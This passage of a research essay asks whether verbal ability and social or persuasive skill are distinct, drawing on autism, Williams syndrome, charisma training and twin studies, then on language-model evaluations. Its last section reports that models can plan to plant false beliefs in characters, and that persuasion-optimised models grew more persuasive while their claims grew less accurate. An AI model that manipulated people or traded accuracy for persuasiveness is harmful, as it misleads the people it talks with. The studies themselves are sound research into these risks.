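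Williams syndrome is weaker evidence about verbal ability. The average IQ is about 55, according to *Computerized False Belief Tasks Impact Mentalizing Ability in People with Williams Syndrome*. *Oral language interventions can improve language outcomes in children with neurodevelopmental disorders* says that language is strong only relative to the person's other abilities, and may be below typical for their age. Early researchers described language in the syndrome as well preserved, but *Pragmatic skills in people with Williams syndrome* says much current research disputes a clear separation between language and other mental abilities. A person with Williams syndrome may sound more articulate than their vocabulary score would suggest, and low general ability could explain some of the poor social judgement.

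Friendliness, fluency and social understanding do not always occur together. An autistic man may explain a contract fluently, without being especially friendly, and have no idea that his listener is offended. A woman with Williams syndrome may chat fluently and with obvious friendliness to a stranger, without realising that the stranger is trying to cheat her.

Neither condition provides the reverse case, in which someone with weak language understands people well. Comparison groups in autism research come closer. *Prior Knowledge, Episodic Control and Theory of Mind in Autism* reports that autistic children do worse on theory of mind tests than non-autistic children with developmental disabilities, even when the latter have considerably lower general intelligence than children without a delay. Low intelligence alone therefore doesn't explain why young autistic children fail these tests.

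### Reasoning out what others see at once

Some autistic people manage social situations well despite weak theory of mind. One explanation is compensation, in which a person reaches the right response in a different way, such as by conscious reasoning. For example, someone who can't tell jokes from lies might learn the rule that a person who says something untrue and laughs is probably joking, though this rule fails when someone laughs nervously while lying.

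*Good social skills despite poor theory of mind* (Livingston, Colvert and colleagues, 2018) looked for compensation in 136 autistic adolescents. A trained examiner observed each adolescent's social behaviour in a standard session. The adolescents also watched cartoons in which one triangle tried to influence what another thought or felt, and described what was happening. Among those who did poorly on the cartoon test, the researchers compared "high compensators", who had shown relatively few social symptoms in the session, with "low compensators", who had shown many.

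| Average score | High compensators (42) | Low compensators (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon test, out of 8 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Verbal IQ | 92.7 | 84.1 |
| Nonverbal IQ | 97.5 | 89.2 |
| Planning and self-control tasks, out of 100 | 83.5 | 74.8 |
| Self-reported anxiety, out of 108 | 31.3 | 23.3 |

The 8.6-point difference in verbal IQ was statistically significant and the 8.3-point difference in nonverbal IQ was not. But the two are so close in size that the study doesn't show that verbal reasoning helps more than other kinds. High compensators also did better on planning and self-control after the researchers controlled for verbal IQ. Compensation may therefore depend on remembering a rule at the right moment and holding back another response, as well as on working out the rule.

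Among adolescents who did well on the cartoon test, IQ did not differ significantly between those with few and those with many social symptoms. Intelligence may matter most for people who can't rely on intuition, although these groups were small. High compensators also did slightly better on the cartoon test than low compensators, so some may have understood other people better. Causation could also run the other way, because a child who gets on with people has more chances to learn from them.

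Results from other studies are mixed. Livingston and colleagues cite one in which autistic adults' success at hiding their difficulties was unrelated to IQ. *Developmental Skills Moderate the Association Between Core Autism Features and Adaptive Behaviour* reports that early social difficulties predicted young children's later everyday functioning only when their developmental skills were far below the level expected for their age. That fits compensation, since children with better skills could use them to get around their difficulties. But the same paper cites nearly opposite results in nine-year-olds, whose autism symptoms were related to everyday functioning only when their IQ was above 80.

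Adults' own accounts show more clearly what the reasoning involves. In *Compensatory strategies below the behavioural surface in autism* (Livingston, Shah and Happé, 2019), 136 adults wrote about how they handle social situations. Of these, 58 had an autism diagnosis, 19 considered themselves autistic without a diagnosis, and 59 reported social difficulties but had no diagnosis and did not consider themselves autistic. They described planning questions in advance, following rules about eye contact, and switching between rules as the situation changed. One woman remembered patterns in people's behaviour and used them to guess what someone might be feeling.

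These strategies helped some people to make friends, find work and live independently, but they were tiring and failed when people were stressed or distracted. They were also too slow for fast conversation, especially when it took an unexpected turn. One man thought he could make "all the right choices" if he had more time to reflect and could choose from a distance. Another compared his strategies to a foreign language that is "never native".

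The participants volunteered and wrote more than 1,200 words each on average, so the study probably attracted people who are used to reasoning in words. It also relied on their own opinion of how well they did. Still, these accounts and the link to IQ are together the clearest human evidence that verbal reasoning can partly substitute for social intuition. A person who reasons this way may behave much like someone with good intuition when there is time to think, but quite differently under time pressure.

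### The double empathy objection

The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argues that social difficulty arises between people, not within the autistic person as the discussion so far has assumed. He calls this the double empathy problem, which *The social self* quotes as "a breakdown in mutual understanding (that can happen between any two people)" and which is more likely when the two have very different dispositions. Non-autistic people may misread autistic people just as autistic people misread them, but the non-autistic way of communicating becomes the standard for social skill because non-autistic people are the majority.

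If Milton is right, autistic people should understand one another well. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's earlier test of this with 72 adults. The first person in each chain heard a story and retold it to the second, who retold it to the third, and so on. Chains of autistic people kept as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost them faster. People also felt more rapport when both partners were autistic or both were non-autistic.

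Crompton and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, using chains of six and adding a factual passage. This time the mixed chains did as well as the others. The data favoured a model that ignored chain type, by a factor of about 8 for the story and 125 for the factual passage. Autistic chains lost story details slightly faster than non-autistic ones, but the researchers had not predicted this and the evidence was weak.

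The rapport ratings also gave little evidence that matching helps. People used a 500-point scale to rate their rapport with the person they had told the passage to. Scores in non-autistic chains were 36 points higher than in mixed chains, but also 33 points higher than in autistic chains, so autistic people felt little or no more rapport with one another than people in mixed chains did. Crompton and colleagues suggest that differences in age, gender and ethnicity within the larger sample may have hidden an effect of matching.

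Other findings are mixed as well. *Communication in Autistic Adults* describes research in which eye contact and small signals of attention, such as "mm-hm", went with more rapport in non-autistic pairs but less in autistic pairs. An examiner who counted such signals would underestimate how well two autistic people were getting on. But *Do you feel me?* cites a study in which non-autistic people were worse at recognising autistic people's facial expressions than non-autistic people's, and autistic people were just as poor at recognising the autistic expressions.

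The replication is good evidence that autistic adults can pass on information accurately to both autistic and non-autistic people. But retelling a passage depends mostly on memory and clear speech, which people with good verbal ability should have. It doesn't require guessing what the listener wants or fears, so the experiment provides little evidence about the difficulties that the Vineland measures.

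If Milton is right, those difficulties mean something different, but verbal ability still isn't enough for social success. If Miriam fails to persuade Ruth because the two of them think differently, her vocabulary hasn't overcome that difference. She might do much better with a colleague who likes three-page memos. Her persuasive skill would then depend partly on whom she had to persuade, so a single score for it would be misleading.

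### Deceiving and persuading

Experiments on deception come closer to persuasion, because a deceiver has to change what someone else believes. *Strategic Deception in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Van Tiel, Deliens and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1992 study by Baron-Cohen in which children hid a penny in one hand and an adult guessed which. Only 2 of 15 autistic children hid the clues that would give the answer away, such as an open hand, compared with 10 of 15 children with learning difficulties and the same average mental age.

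Van Tiel and colleagues tested whether autistic adults have the same trouble. They had 27 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults, with average IQs of 119 and 116, play a treasure hunt against a computer. In one half of the game, the computer couldn't see the treasure and followed the player's movements, so the player could lead it into a trap by first moving the wrong way. In the other half, the player and the computer switched roles.

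The autistic adults deceived the computer and avoided its tricks as often as the others, and more often in complex cases. But they deceived less at first, improved faster, and took longer to detect deception. This is consistent with consciously working out the opponent's behaviour. The game suited that approach because the rules were explicit, the opponent was predictable, and players had ten seconds for each move. They also did not have to control their facial expressions or read anyone else's.

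People can also deceive someone without understanding why the deception works. In *Deceptive behaviour in autism*, 6 of 14 autistic adolescents and adults passed a deception task, but only 2 of the 6 could correctly say where their opponent would look for the hidden object. The other four may have learned only which move wins. In *Making Deception Fun*, four autistic children and adolescents learned through rules, examples and practice to play friendly tricks, and could then play tricks they hadn't been taught.

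Persuading someone often requires guessing what they feel as well as what they believe. In *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old*, Barajas, Linero and Alarcón (2022) tested 143 children without developmental conditions. Children who were better at working out what others felt produced more varied arguments and more arguments tailored to the listener. Skill at working out beliefs alone did not predict this. But the researchers scored the children's arguments, so the study doesn't show whether those arguments would have persuaded anyone. Verbal ability may also have helped with both tasks.

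Compensation should therefore help most with persuasion that allows time to prepare. Before writing to Ruth, Miriam could go through a list of what people tend to lose when an office changes its systems, including their jobs. In a meeting, she would have a second or two to notice Ruth's silence and decide what it meant. The typed conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were closer to writing to Ruth than to meeting her, since the persuaders had longer to reply than people do in speech.

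An autistic person may also work out exactly what a listener needs to hear but never get the chance to say it, because the listener has already formed a poor opinion of them. Crompton and colleagues cite research in which non-autistic people quickly judged autistic people unfavourably because of how they came across, and were then less willing to talk to them.

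## Training studies and twin studies

Many of the autistic adults who described their strategies to Livingston and colleagues had taught themselves rules for getting on with people. Courses for managers, counsellors and negotiators aim to teach something similar. An adult's vocabulary hardly changes in the few weeks of such a course, so if people finish it more persuasive, they must have gained something else. Verbal ability isn't fixed, though some people assume it is when they argue that social skill must be separate because it can be learned. Even if one is easier to learn than the other, that is weak evidence that they are separate.

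### Teaching managers to be charismatic

Leadership researchers use "charisma" for influence that works through symbols, emotions and values rather than rewards and orders. In *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti (2011) broke it down into twelve tactics. Nine concern what a speaker says: metaphors, stories, contrasts, lists, rhetorical questions, moral conviction, voicing what the group feels, setting high goals, and showing confidence that the group can reach them. The other three are gestures, facial expressions and an animated voice.

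In their first experiment, 34 middle managers at a large Swiss company volunteered for training, and the researchers randomly chose half to receive it straight away. These managers attended a five-hour workshop, where they watched film scenes, wrote short speeches in pairs and got feedback. Each then wrote a plan for using the tactics, discussed it with the trainer for about an hour and practised at work. The researchers estimated that this took at least 30 hours per person.

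About ten bosses, colleagues and subordinates rated each manager's charisma a month before the workshop and again three months after it. The researchers asked the managers not to tell the raters about the training. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating rose from 2.46 to 2.99 for trained managers and from 2.49 to 2.88 for untrained managers, so most of the rise did not come from the training. Antonakis and colleagues suspect that the managers may have behaved better because they knew they would be rated again. The researchers also reworded the rating scale between the two rounds, which could have raised everyone's score.

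After the researchers controlled for the earlier ratings and a few other differences, the trained managers were about 0.15 points ahead. The researchers converted this to 0.47 standard deviations, which would put about 68% of trained managers above the median untrained manager.

The raters also judged other qualities on a scale from 0 to 8. The intervals below are calculated from the published coefficients.

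| Quality | Trained managers' advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles a typical leader | 0.38 | 0.05 to 0.71 |
| Liked as a leader | 0.27 | 0.01 to 0.53 |
| Competent as a leader | 0.40 | 0.09 to 0.71 |
| Easily trusted | 0.14 | −0.19 to 0.47 |
| Able to influence others easily | 0.21 | −0.23 to 0.65 |

The last quality is the closest to persuasion, and the training had no significant effect on it, though the interval does not rule out a useful gain. Antonakis and colleagues also report that charisma predicted all five ratings, including influence. But that analysis relied on both who received the training and how charismatic the managers had seemed before the study, and the earlier ratings were a much better predictor. The result therefore mainly shows that colleagues think well of managers who already seemed charismatic.

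In the second experiment, 41 MBA students each gave a four-minute speech defending a drastic and unpopular plan to an imaginary staff. They then took 20 hours of classes, did a good deal of work at home, and gave the speech again with the same main content. Another 135 students rated the speeches without knowing that some came after training, and no rater saw the same speaker twice.

Speakers used about three of the twelve tactics before the course and about six after it. Those who used more tactics got higher ratings for influence, trust and competence. Because there was no control group, the researchers also scored untaught communication skills, such as clear pronunciation and a logical structure. These improved too, and adjusting for them cut the estimated effect of the training by more than a third, to 0.75 standard deviations. Even that may be too high, because one coder scored all the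 first speeches and another scored all the second. The two had agreed on 85% of their judgements in a trial, but if the second coder was slightly more generous, the difference would look like an effect of training.

The paper's average effect of 0.62 combines these two results, although they measure different things. The 0.47 comes from colleagues' opinions of a manager's charisma. The 0.75 comes from a count of the tactics students used, which is likely to rise after weeks of studying those same metaphors and gestures.

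Later studies support the basic result. In *The Charismulator*, observers' ratings of charisma rose more for people who practised nonverbal cues in virtual reality than for a randomly assigned control group. FORRT's replication register entry *Can Charisma Be Taught?* lists Klüser and colleagues' 2026 replication of the original study. Leaders again used more of the tactics after training, and their followers generally rated them more highly, though not on every outcome.

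None of these experiments shows that the people trained changed anyone's mind. The staff were imaginary, so they could not accept or reject the plan, and nobody recorded whether the Swiss managers' teams did anything differently.

### What charismatic speeches get people to do

In *Just Words?*, Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues (2021) also tested whether a charismatic speech makes people work harder. They hired temporary workers in Birmingham to stuff envelopes at home for a children's hospital's fundraising campaign. Before the workers left with the materials, a professional actor gave them a five-minute motivational speech. One group heard a standard speech, a second heard a charismatic one with much the same content, and a third heard the standard speech and could also earn 12 pence for each envelope beyond the first 220.

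The 106 workers in the study didn't know they were taking part in research. Those who heard the standard speech completed an average of 231 envelopes, compared with 271 for those who heard the charismatic speech and 278 for those offered extra pay. The charismatic speech therefore raised output by about 17%. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from almost no gain to about 34%, but it measures work completed rather than opinions of the speaker.

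The same actor gave both speeches, so his vocabulary and his understanding of people can't have differed between them, yet the workers who heard one speech did more work. A better script and livelier delivery can therefore make someone more persuasive without changing their abilities. But the workers had already agreed to do the job and had no reason to resist. Miriam could learn to open with a story and still not know that Ruth was afraid of losing her job.

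The effect has been hard to reproduce in other settings. *Effects of charismatic leadership and rewards on individual performance* (2020) describes a first attempt, with 118 people and a video instead of a live speaker, in which charisma did not affect output. A second attempt with 274 people reproduced the effect, after the researchers chose a charity whose beneficiaries were culturally closer to the workers.

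Ernst, Banks and colleagues (2021), in *Virtual charismatic leadership and signaling theory*, pooled ten experiments, including their own in five countries. Charismatic tactics raised performance by 0.52 standard deviations in the four in-person experiments, but the average effect in the six online experiments was 0.01.

Written messages have also given mixed results. The team that ran the envelope experiment rewrote messages from students to include more of the tactics, but the new versions were no better than the originals at persuading people to contribute to a shared fund. In *How (not) to motivate online workers*, Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues found that a written message increased workers' output only when it used a broad set of tactics and included numerical goals. Messages with only some of the tactics could reduce output.

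Nine of the twelve tactics consist of words, yet they often work much less well in writing than in person. This suggests that a live speaker contributes something a script lacks. The difference may come from the voice and face, or from people paying more attention to someone in the room. In either case, the person who writes the best speech may not be the best person to deliver it.

### Courses in emotional intelligence

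Charisma courses teach people to address a group, while emotional intelligence courses teach them to read and handle individuals' feelings. *How Efficient Are Emotional Intelligence Trainings*, a 2018 meta-analysis by Hodzic and colleagues, pooled 28 samples of healthy adults. Scores rose moderately between the start and end of training, and the gain remained at follow-up. Mattingly and Kraiger reached a similar conclusion in *Can emotional intelligence be trained?* (2019), which covered 58 studies, some with control groups. The effects were larger in published studies than in dissertations, so published studies probably overstate the benefits of training.

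Both self-ratings and scores on tests with right and wrong answers tend to rise after training. Mattingly and Kraiger found gains of roughly similar size on both kinds of measure, but Hodzic and colleagues found that the size of the gain depended on which model of emotional intelligence a study followed. Many studies use only one kind of measure, which makes it hard to compare gains between the two.

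Self-ratings can rise after a course just because people expect to have improved. A gain on a performance test is better evidence, but it may come from learning which answers the test rewards. For example, a course that teaches people to acknowledge a colleague's disappointment before offering advice also teaches them the answers to some questions about managing emotions.

Such a course may also teach words for feelings, and knowing these words could by itself raise scores on questions about understanding emotions. An ordinary vocabulary test would contain too few of these words to show any change, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that verbal knowledge played no part.

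QIC-WD's *Emotional Intelligence Training*, a summary for employers, recommends that researchers report their methods more fully and study more kinds of outcome. A higher test score after training doesn't establish that people persuade others more often, which is the outcome that matters here.

### Counsellors and negotiators

Motivational interviewing is closer to targeted persuasion. A counsellor who wants a client to drink less asks questions, rather than arguing for it, and reflects the answers back until the client states their own reasons for changing. Daniel did something like this with Ruth when he found out what she cared about before proposing anything.

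Researchers can record counselling sessions and have trained observers score them. In *A Small Study of Training in Motivational Interviewing* (2001), Miller and Mount followed 22 counsellors through a workshop. The counsellors reported large gains in skill, but observers found only modest changes in their practice. The clients' responses didn't change in the ways that usually predict success.

A larger experiment by Miller, Yahne and colleagues (2004), *A Randomized Trial of Methods to Help Clinicians Learn Motivational Interviewing*, randomly assigned 140 professionals to different kinds of training or to a waiting list. Those who attended a workshop improved more than those on the waiting list, according to observers who scored recordings of their sessions. Coaching or feedback on their own sessions improved their skill further, and the gains mostly lasted through a year of follow-up.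 The professionals' ratings of their own skill were unrelated to the observers' scores, which is a reason to doubt any study in this field that relies on self-ratings.

These professionals learned to hold a different kind of conversation in a few days of teaching and some months of coaching, far too little time to change their general verbal ability. But observers scored whether they followed the method, and the smaller study shows that a counsellor can follow it better without having more effect on the client.

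In negotiation, researchers can score the agreement itself. Nadler, Thompson and Van Boven (2003), in *Learning Negotiation Skills*, compared four ways of teaching people to find deals that suit both sides. People who watched others negotiate well improved the most, yet they were the worst at explaining the principles behind their improvement. This is some of the best evidence from training that social performance can improve without a matching ability to explain it, although reaching a good agreement in a negotiation game depends on spotting trades as well as on persuading the other side.

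The coaching of elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, which did measure attitude change, produced a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

### Schooling and verbal ability

Verbal ability can change too, and schooling is the clearest cause. People who stay at school longer have higher IQs, but that could be because cleverer children stay longer. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, all from studies designed to avoid this problem.

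Some of the studies measured intelligence before and after additional schooling, and implied a gain of about 1.2 IQ points for each extra year. Others used changes in the law that forced some children to stay at school longer than those born slightly earlier, and found a gain of about 2.1 points. A third group compared children of nearly the same age who fell on either side of the cut-off date for starting school. These found a gain of about 5.2 points, though they tested children soon after the schooling. The gains appeared in every broad kind of mental ability the studies covered.

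If the gains from successive years add up, which is uncertain, four more years of school at 2.1 points each would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 71st. But schooling may raise scores without raising general mental ability (g). Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) analysed the scores of 1,091 Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and further tests at about 70. The results best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills directly without raising g.

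### What twins show

Some people cite twin studies as evidence that verbal ability is fixed. These studies estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that comes from genetic differences. Identical twins share nearly all their genetic variants, while fraternal twins share on average about half of those that differ between people. Researchers can therefore estimate heritability by doubling the difference between the two kinds of twins' correlations. If identical twins' vocabulary scores correlate at .80 and fraternal twins' at .50, the estimate is 2 × (.80 − .50) = .60. In this calculation, the home that twins share accounts for another .20, and the remaining .20 comes from measurement error and experiences that only one twin had.

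Heritability estimates for mental ability rise with age. Haworth and colleagues (2010) combined data on 11,000 pairs of twins from four countries and put the heritability of general mental ability at 41% at age 9, 55% at 12 and 66% at 17. For verbal IQ, Hoekstra, Bartels and Boomsma (2007) found a rise from about 50% at age 5 to more than 80% at 18 in a much smaller group of Dutch twins. The estimates probably rise in part because older children choose more of their own surroundings. For example, a girl who enjoys words reads more, which widens the gap between her vocabulary and her brother's.

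High heritability doesn't limit how much an ability can change. Height is highly heritable, yet South Korean women born in 1996 were on average about 20 centimetres taller than those born a century earlier. If better schools added three points to every child's IQ, twins would resemble one another as much as before, so the heritability would stay the same.

Genes seem to matter less for reading other people. *The Genetic and Environmental Origins of Emotional and Cognitive Empathy* (Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues, 2020) pooled twin studies and estimated a heritability of 48% for sharing other people's feelings and 27% for working out what those feelings are. *Genome-Wide Meta-Analysis of Cognitive Empathy* (Warrier, Grasby and colleagues, 2018) estimated a heritability of 28% for scores on the Eyes Test, with an interval from 13% to 42%.

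Measurement error explains part of the gap between 28% and 80%, because it makes identical twins' scores differ and so lowers heritability estimates. If the Eyes Test has a reliability of .60, correcting for this error raises its heritability from 28% to 47%. For a vocabulary test with a reliability of .90, the same correction raises it from 80% to 89%. Error would lower the estimate much more in a twin study of persuasion. A score based on eight of the typed policy conversations had an estimated reliability of .017, so even if persuasive skill were entirely genetic, a study using that score would put its heritability below 2%.

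Different heritabilities also don't show that different genes are involved. If the same variants affected vocabulary and the Eyes Test, with heritabilities of 80% and 28%, they would produce a correlation of √(.80 × .28) = .47 between the two scores. *Sty in the Mind's Eye* found a correlation of only .25 before correction. Even if genes caused all of it, the genetic influences on the two tests would correlate at about .25 ÷ .47 = .53. Because the Eyes Test's heritability is uncertain, this figure could be from about .4 to .8. This suggests that the genetic influences overlap but aren't identical, though the numbers come from different samples. Warrier and colleagues also found a genetic overlap between the Eyes Test and measures of mental ability and education.

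Upbringing connects verbal and social ability as well. Hughes, Jaffee and colleagues (2005), in *Origins of Individual Differences in Theory of Mind*, tested 1,116 pairs of five-year-old twins. Differences in environment explained most of the variation in theory of mind, and the twins' shared home environment accounted for more than half of its correlation with verbal ability. Parents who talk a lot about what people think and want may be teaching both skills.

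### Comparing the gains

Thirty hours of charisma training raised colleagues' ratings of managers by 0.47 standard deviations, while a year of school raises IQ by 0.08 to 0.35 standard deviations. This difference doesn't show that social skill is much easier to change than intelligence, because the colleagues were judging something close to what the course had taught, while schools don't train students for intelligence tests.

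Narrow verbal training can produce large gains too. If Daniel spent an afternoon learning the answer words in the Eyes Test, such as "pensive" and "despondent", he would do much better on a vocabulary test of those words and probably somewhat better on the Eyes Test. But his general skill with words would hardly change, and he would understand Ruth no better.

A fairer experiment would test people on situations the course did not cover. For example, managers on a public-speaking course might each try to persuade one reluctant colleague and take a broad vocabulary test, both before and after the course. If they became better at persuading individuals while their vocabulary stayed the same, the course would have improved something more general than speech-making.

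Such an experiment would have to be large. A course that made ordinary people 30% more persuasive would raise the attitude shift they produce in a typed conversation from 4.7 points to 6.1. Under the earlier assumption about noise, researchers would need about 1,800 conversations with trained persuaders and as many with untrained ones to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. The two charisma experiments had 75 participants in total, none of whom had to persuade anyone under observation.

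## What measurements of language models show

The charisma workshops changed how managers spoke but left their vocabularies much the same. Developers do something similar to language models on a far larger scale. A model begins as a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pre-training, a program adjusts the parameters to make the model better at predicting the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. The model gains most of its vocabulary and knowledge at this stage, but it may still follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. In post-training, developers train it further on example conversations and on ratings that make some kinds of reply more likely. This can make the model politer, readier to refuse or more persuasive.

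Researchers can train one copy of a model to persuade, leave another unchanged and compare the two, which they couldn't do with people. They can also give hundreds of models the same tests and see which scores correlate.

### A general factor in models

Models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, as people do. In the first factor analysis of models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting text) in the scores of 29 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension correlated at .51 with reasoning and .43 with language modelling.

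Analyses of more models found something closer to a single ability. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found that one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), one component accounted for 75% of the variation across eight Danish-language tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports the same figure for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks.

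If one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in benchmark scores, a typical benchmark correlates .87 (√.75) with that factor, and two typical benchmarks correlate .75 (.87 × .87) with each other. That is about twice the .38 correlation between social intelligence and verbal knowledge in people. But the comparison exaggerates how unified a model's abilities are, because models differ from one another much more than adults do. If a psychologist tested five-year-olds together with adults, vocabulary and arithmetic would correlate very highly, since both improve with age. Models' scores on different benchmarks likewise rise together with size and training. Among models whose general ability varied only half as much, a correlation of .75 would fall to about .43.

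These analyses provide little evidence about social ability. Ilić and Gignac's tests covered reasoning, subject knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. A model that is good at one of these is probably good at the others, but none of them requires it to understand or influence anyone. To find out whether social skill correlates with these abilities, researchers would have to give many models social tests too. Multiple-choice tests are cheap to run, but tests that involve persuading real people are very expensive.

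### Emotional intelligence and theory of mind tests

The first results on emotional tests depended heavily on the test. *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that some models reached human-level scores, though apparently in a different way from people. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reported that GPT-4 got only 64.7% of the questions right on a test of applying emotional knowledge, considerably below the human average. One question asked how to answer a late-night text from a friend who had just had a breakup. Both results are out of date, because much stronger models have replaced the ones tested.

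*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) covers nine later models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Models that were very good at perceiving emotions often failed to stay empathetic throughout a conversation. In people, too, recognising emotions is only weakly related to understanding or managing them. However, empathy in a conversation is harder to score than emotion recognition, because a question about which emotion someone feels can have a right answer. Noise in the empathy scores could make the two abilities look less related than they are.

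Familiarity with a social test can raise a language model's score, whereas unfamiliar words can lower a person's, as they do in the Eyes Test. Models' training text contains many descriptions of the false-belief test, often with the answer. A model may also have learned that people in stories look for things where they left them, which is enough to pass the test without a concept of belief.

One way to check is to alter the story. Suppose the woman who left her keys in a drawer can see through the door of the cupboard that now holds them. She no longer has a false belief, but a model that relies on the familiar pattern will still answer "in the drawer". *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) cites early studies in which slight changes to such stories sharply lowered models' accuracy. Their 2026 follow-up adds two studies, both from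 2026, that also found inconsistent performance. These results are good evidence that some correct answers came from familiar patterns. They are weaker evidence that a model has no theory of mind, because altered stories can be harder for people too, and a fair comparison would need people's scores.

Another way is to have the model cause a character to hold a belief instead of answering questions about it. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave six models goals such as making one character falsely believe that another was in the break room. The models could move characters and objects between rooms, so they had to control what each character saw. Some goals concerned beliefs about other characters' beliefs, and some required achieving two or three aims together. Forty people divided the same 600 tasks between them, attempting 15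 each on a click-and-drag display.

GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to do better than the people. Like them, it was worse at creating false beliefs than true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on false-belief tasks when it had to act than when it answered questions about equivalent stories. Its odds of success fell to about an eighth, which would reduce a success rate of 80% to 33%. GPT-5 did about equally well in both formats, so its question-and-answer results were a better guide to what it could do than Claude's were.

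Slater and colleagues also set each task in five places, including a hospital, a hotel and a wedding reception. Only the names of the rooms and objects changed, yet GPT-5's success varied more from place to place than people's did, so familiar wording may still have helped it. The comparison with people is rough, because the human participants had to pass two easy tasks before taking part and used a different interface from the models.

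The result shows that a recent model can plan how to change what others believe. But the characters had no wishes, and the model always had information about what each of them had seen, whereas Miriam had difficulty with Ruth because she didn't know what Ruth was thinking.

### Model size, post-training and persuasion

Language models have out-persuaded even elite debaters in typed conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes one model more persuasive than another. They had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK, and measured each model's effect as the difference in agreement, on a 100-point scale, between people who talked with it and people who had no persuasive conversation.

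Larger models persuaded people more. The researchers measured size by estimated pre-training computation, and each tenfold increase went with a gain of 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). When they gave a set of openly available models identical post-training, so that little except pre-training differed, the gain was 1.83 points. General capability therefore seems to make a model more persuasive.

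Post-training could matter more than size. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size made no reliable difference to persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted attitudes by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two were about the same size. The newer version also shifted attitudes more than GPT-4.5 (10.5 points) and Grok-3 (9.1), which are thought to be considerably larger. In a direct comparison, the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o was 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points expected from a hundredfold increase in computation.

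The two versions may have differed in other abilities as well, so this comparison doesn't isolate persuasive skill. Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to isolating it by training models specifically to persuade. In one method, they trained a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. In the other, they used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, which predicts how much each possible reply will change the person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one.

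Imitation added 0.26 points on average, which was not statistically significant. The reward model added 2.32 points to the openly available models. It raised Llama 3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. That score was level with or slightly ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but behind the March 2025 version.

Llama wrote the replies, but the reward model that judged which would work best was a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. The pair was more capable than Llama by itself, so the result doesn't show that a small model can catch up with a large one through training in persuasion alone. It does show that picking better replies, which improves what Daniel calls the choice of approach, can increase a model's effect by about half without improving its skill with words.

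For models from the leading companies, using the reward model to choose among 12 candidate replies added only 0.63 points on average, possibly because the replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

Instructions also made a difference. A model's effect was 8.3 points when it was simply told to be persuasive and 10.6 when it was told to supply facts and evidence. Two approaches that depend more on the listener did worse than the plain instruction. One was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the other person's experiences and listens without judging.

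Information about the listener helped very little, increasing persuasion by an average of 0.43 points. In some conversations the model was given the person's rating of the issue and their reasons for it. In others it had been trained on personal data or used a reward model that drew on such data. Adapting to the individual may add little when strangers discuss national policy, or these models may have made poor use of the information. A conversation also reveals a good deal about someone's views, so the extra information would add less.

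The models persuaded mainly by making claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A model could become much more persuasive on this measure without getting any better at understanding a particular person.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) examined whether the same conversations can both change people's minds and get them to act. They ran two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, in which models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to get people to sign one of eight real petitions. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website.

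Conversations with a model raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the conversations that increased support for a petition the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The two effects correlated at .05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and at .18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

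The correlations are imprecise because they rest on only fifteen data points in the first experiment and eight in the second. The 95% intervals run from about −.47 to .55 in the first and from −.60 to .79 in the second, so a fairly strong relation could have gone unnoticed. Noise in each estimated effect would also pull the correlations towards zero.

The findings on information are more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the model to supply facts about the issue increased support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but signatures rose about equally under both. In the second, the same instruction was among the best at changing attitudes but produced the smallest increase in signatures, 16.2 percentage points. Letting the model combine all the other strategies produced the largest increase, 23.7 points. The next most successful strategies were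 asking people to plan when and how they would act and asking them to agree to small steps first.

Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A sympathetic person only needs to be prompted to sign, which takes little insight into why someone might refuse. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that a model could persuade someone like Ruth, who opposed the change from the start.

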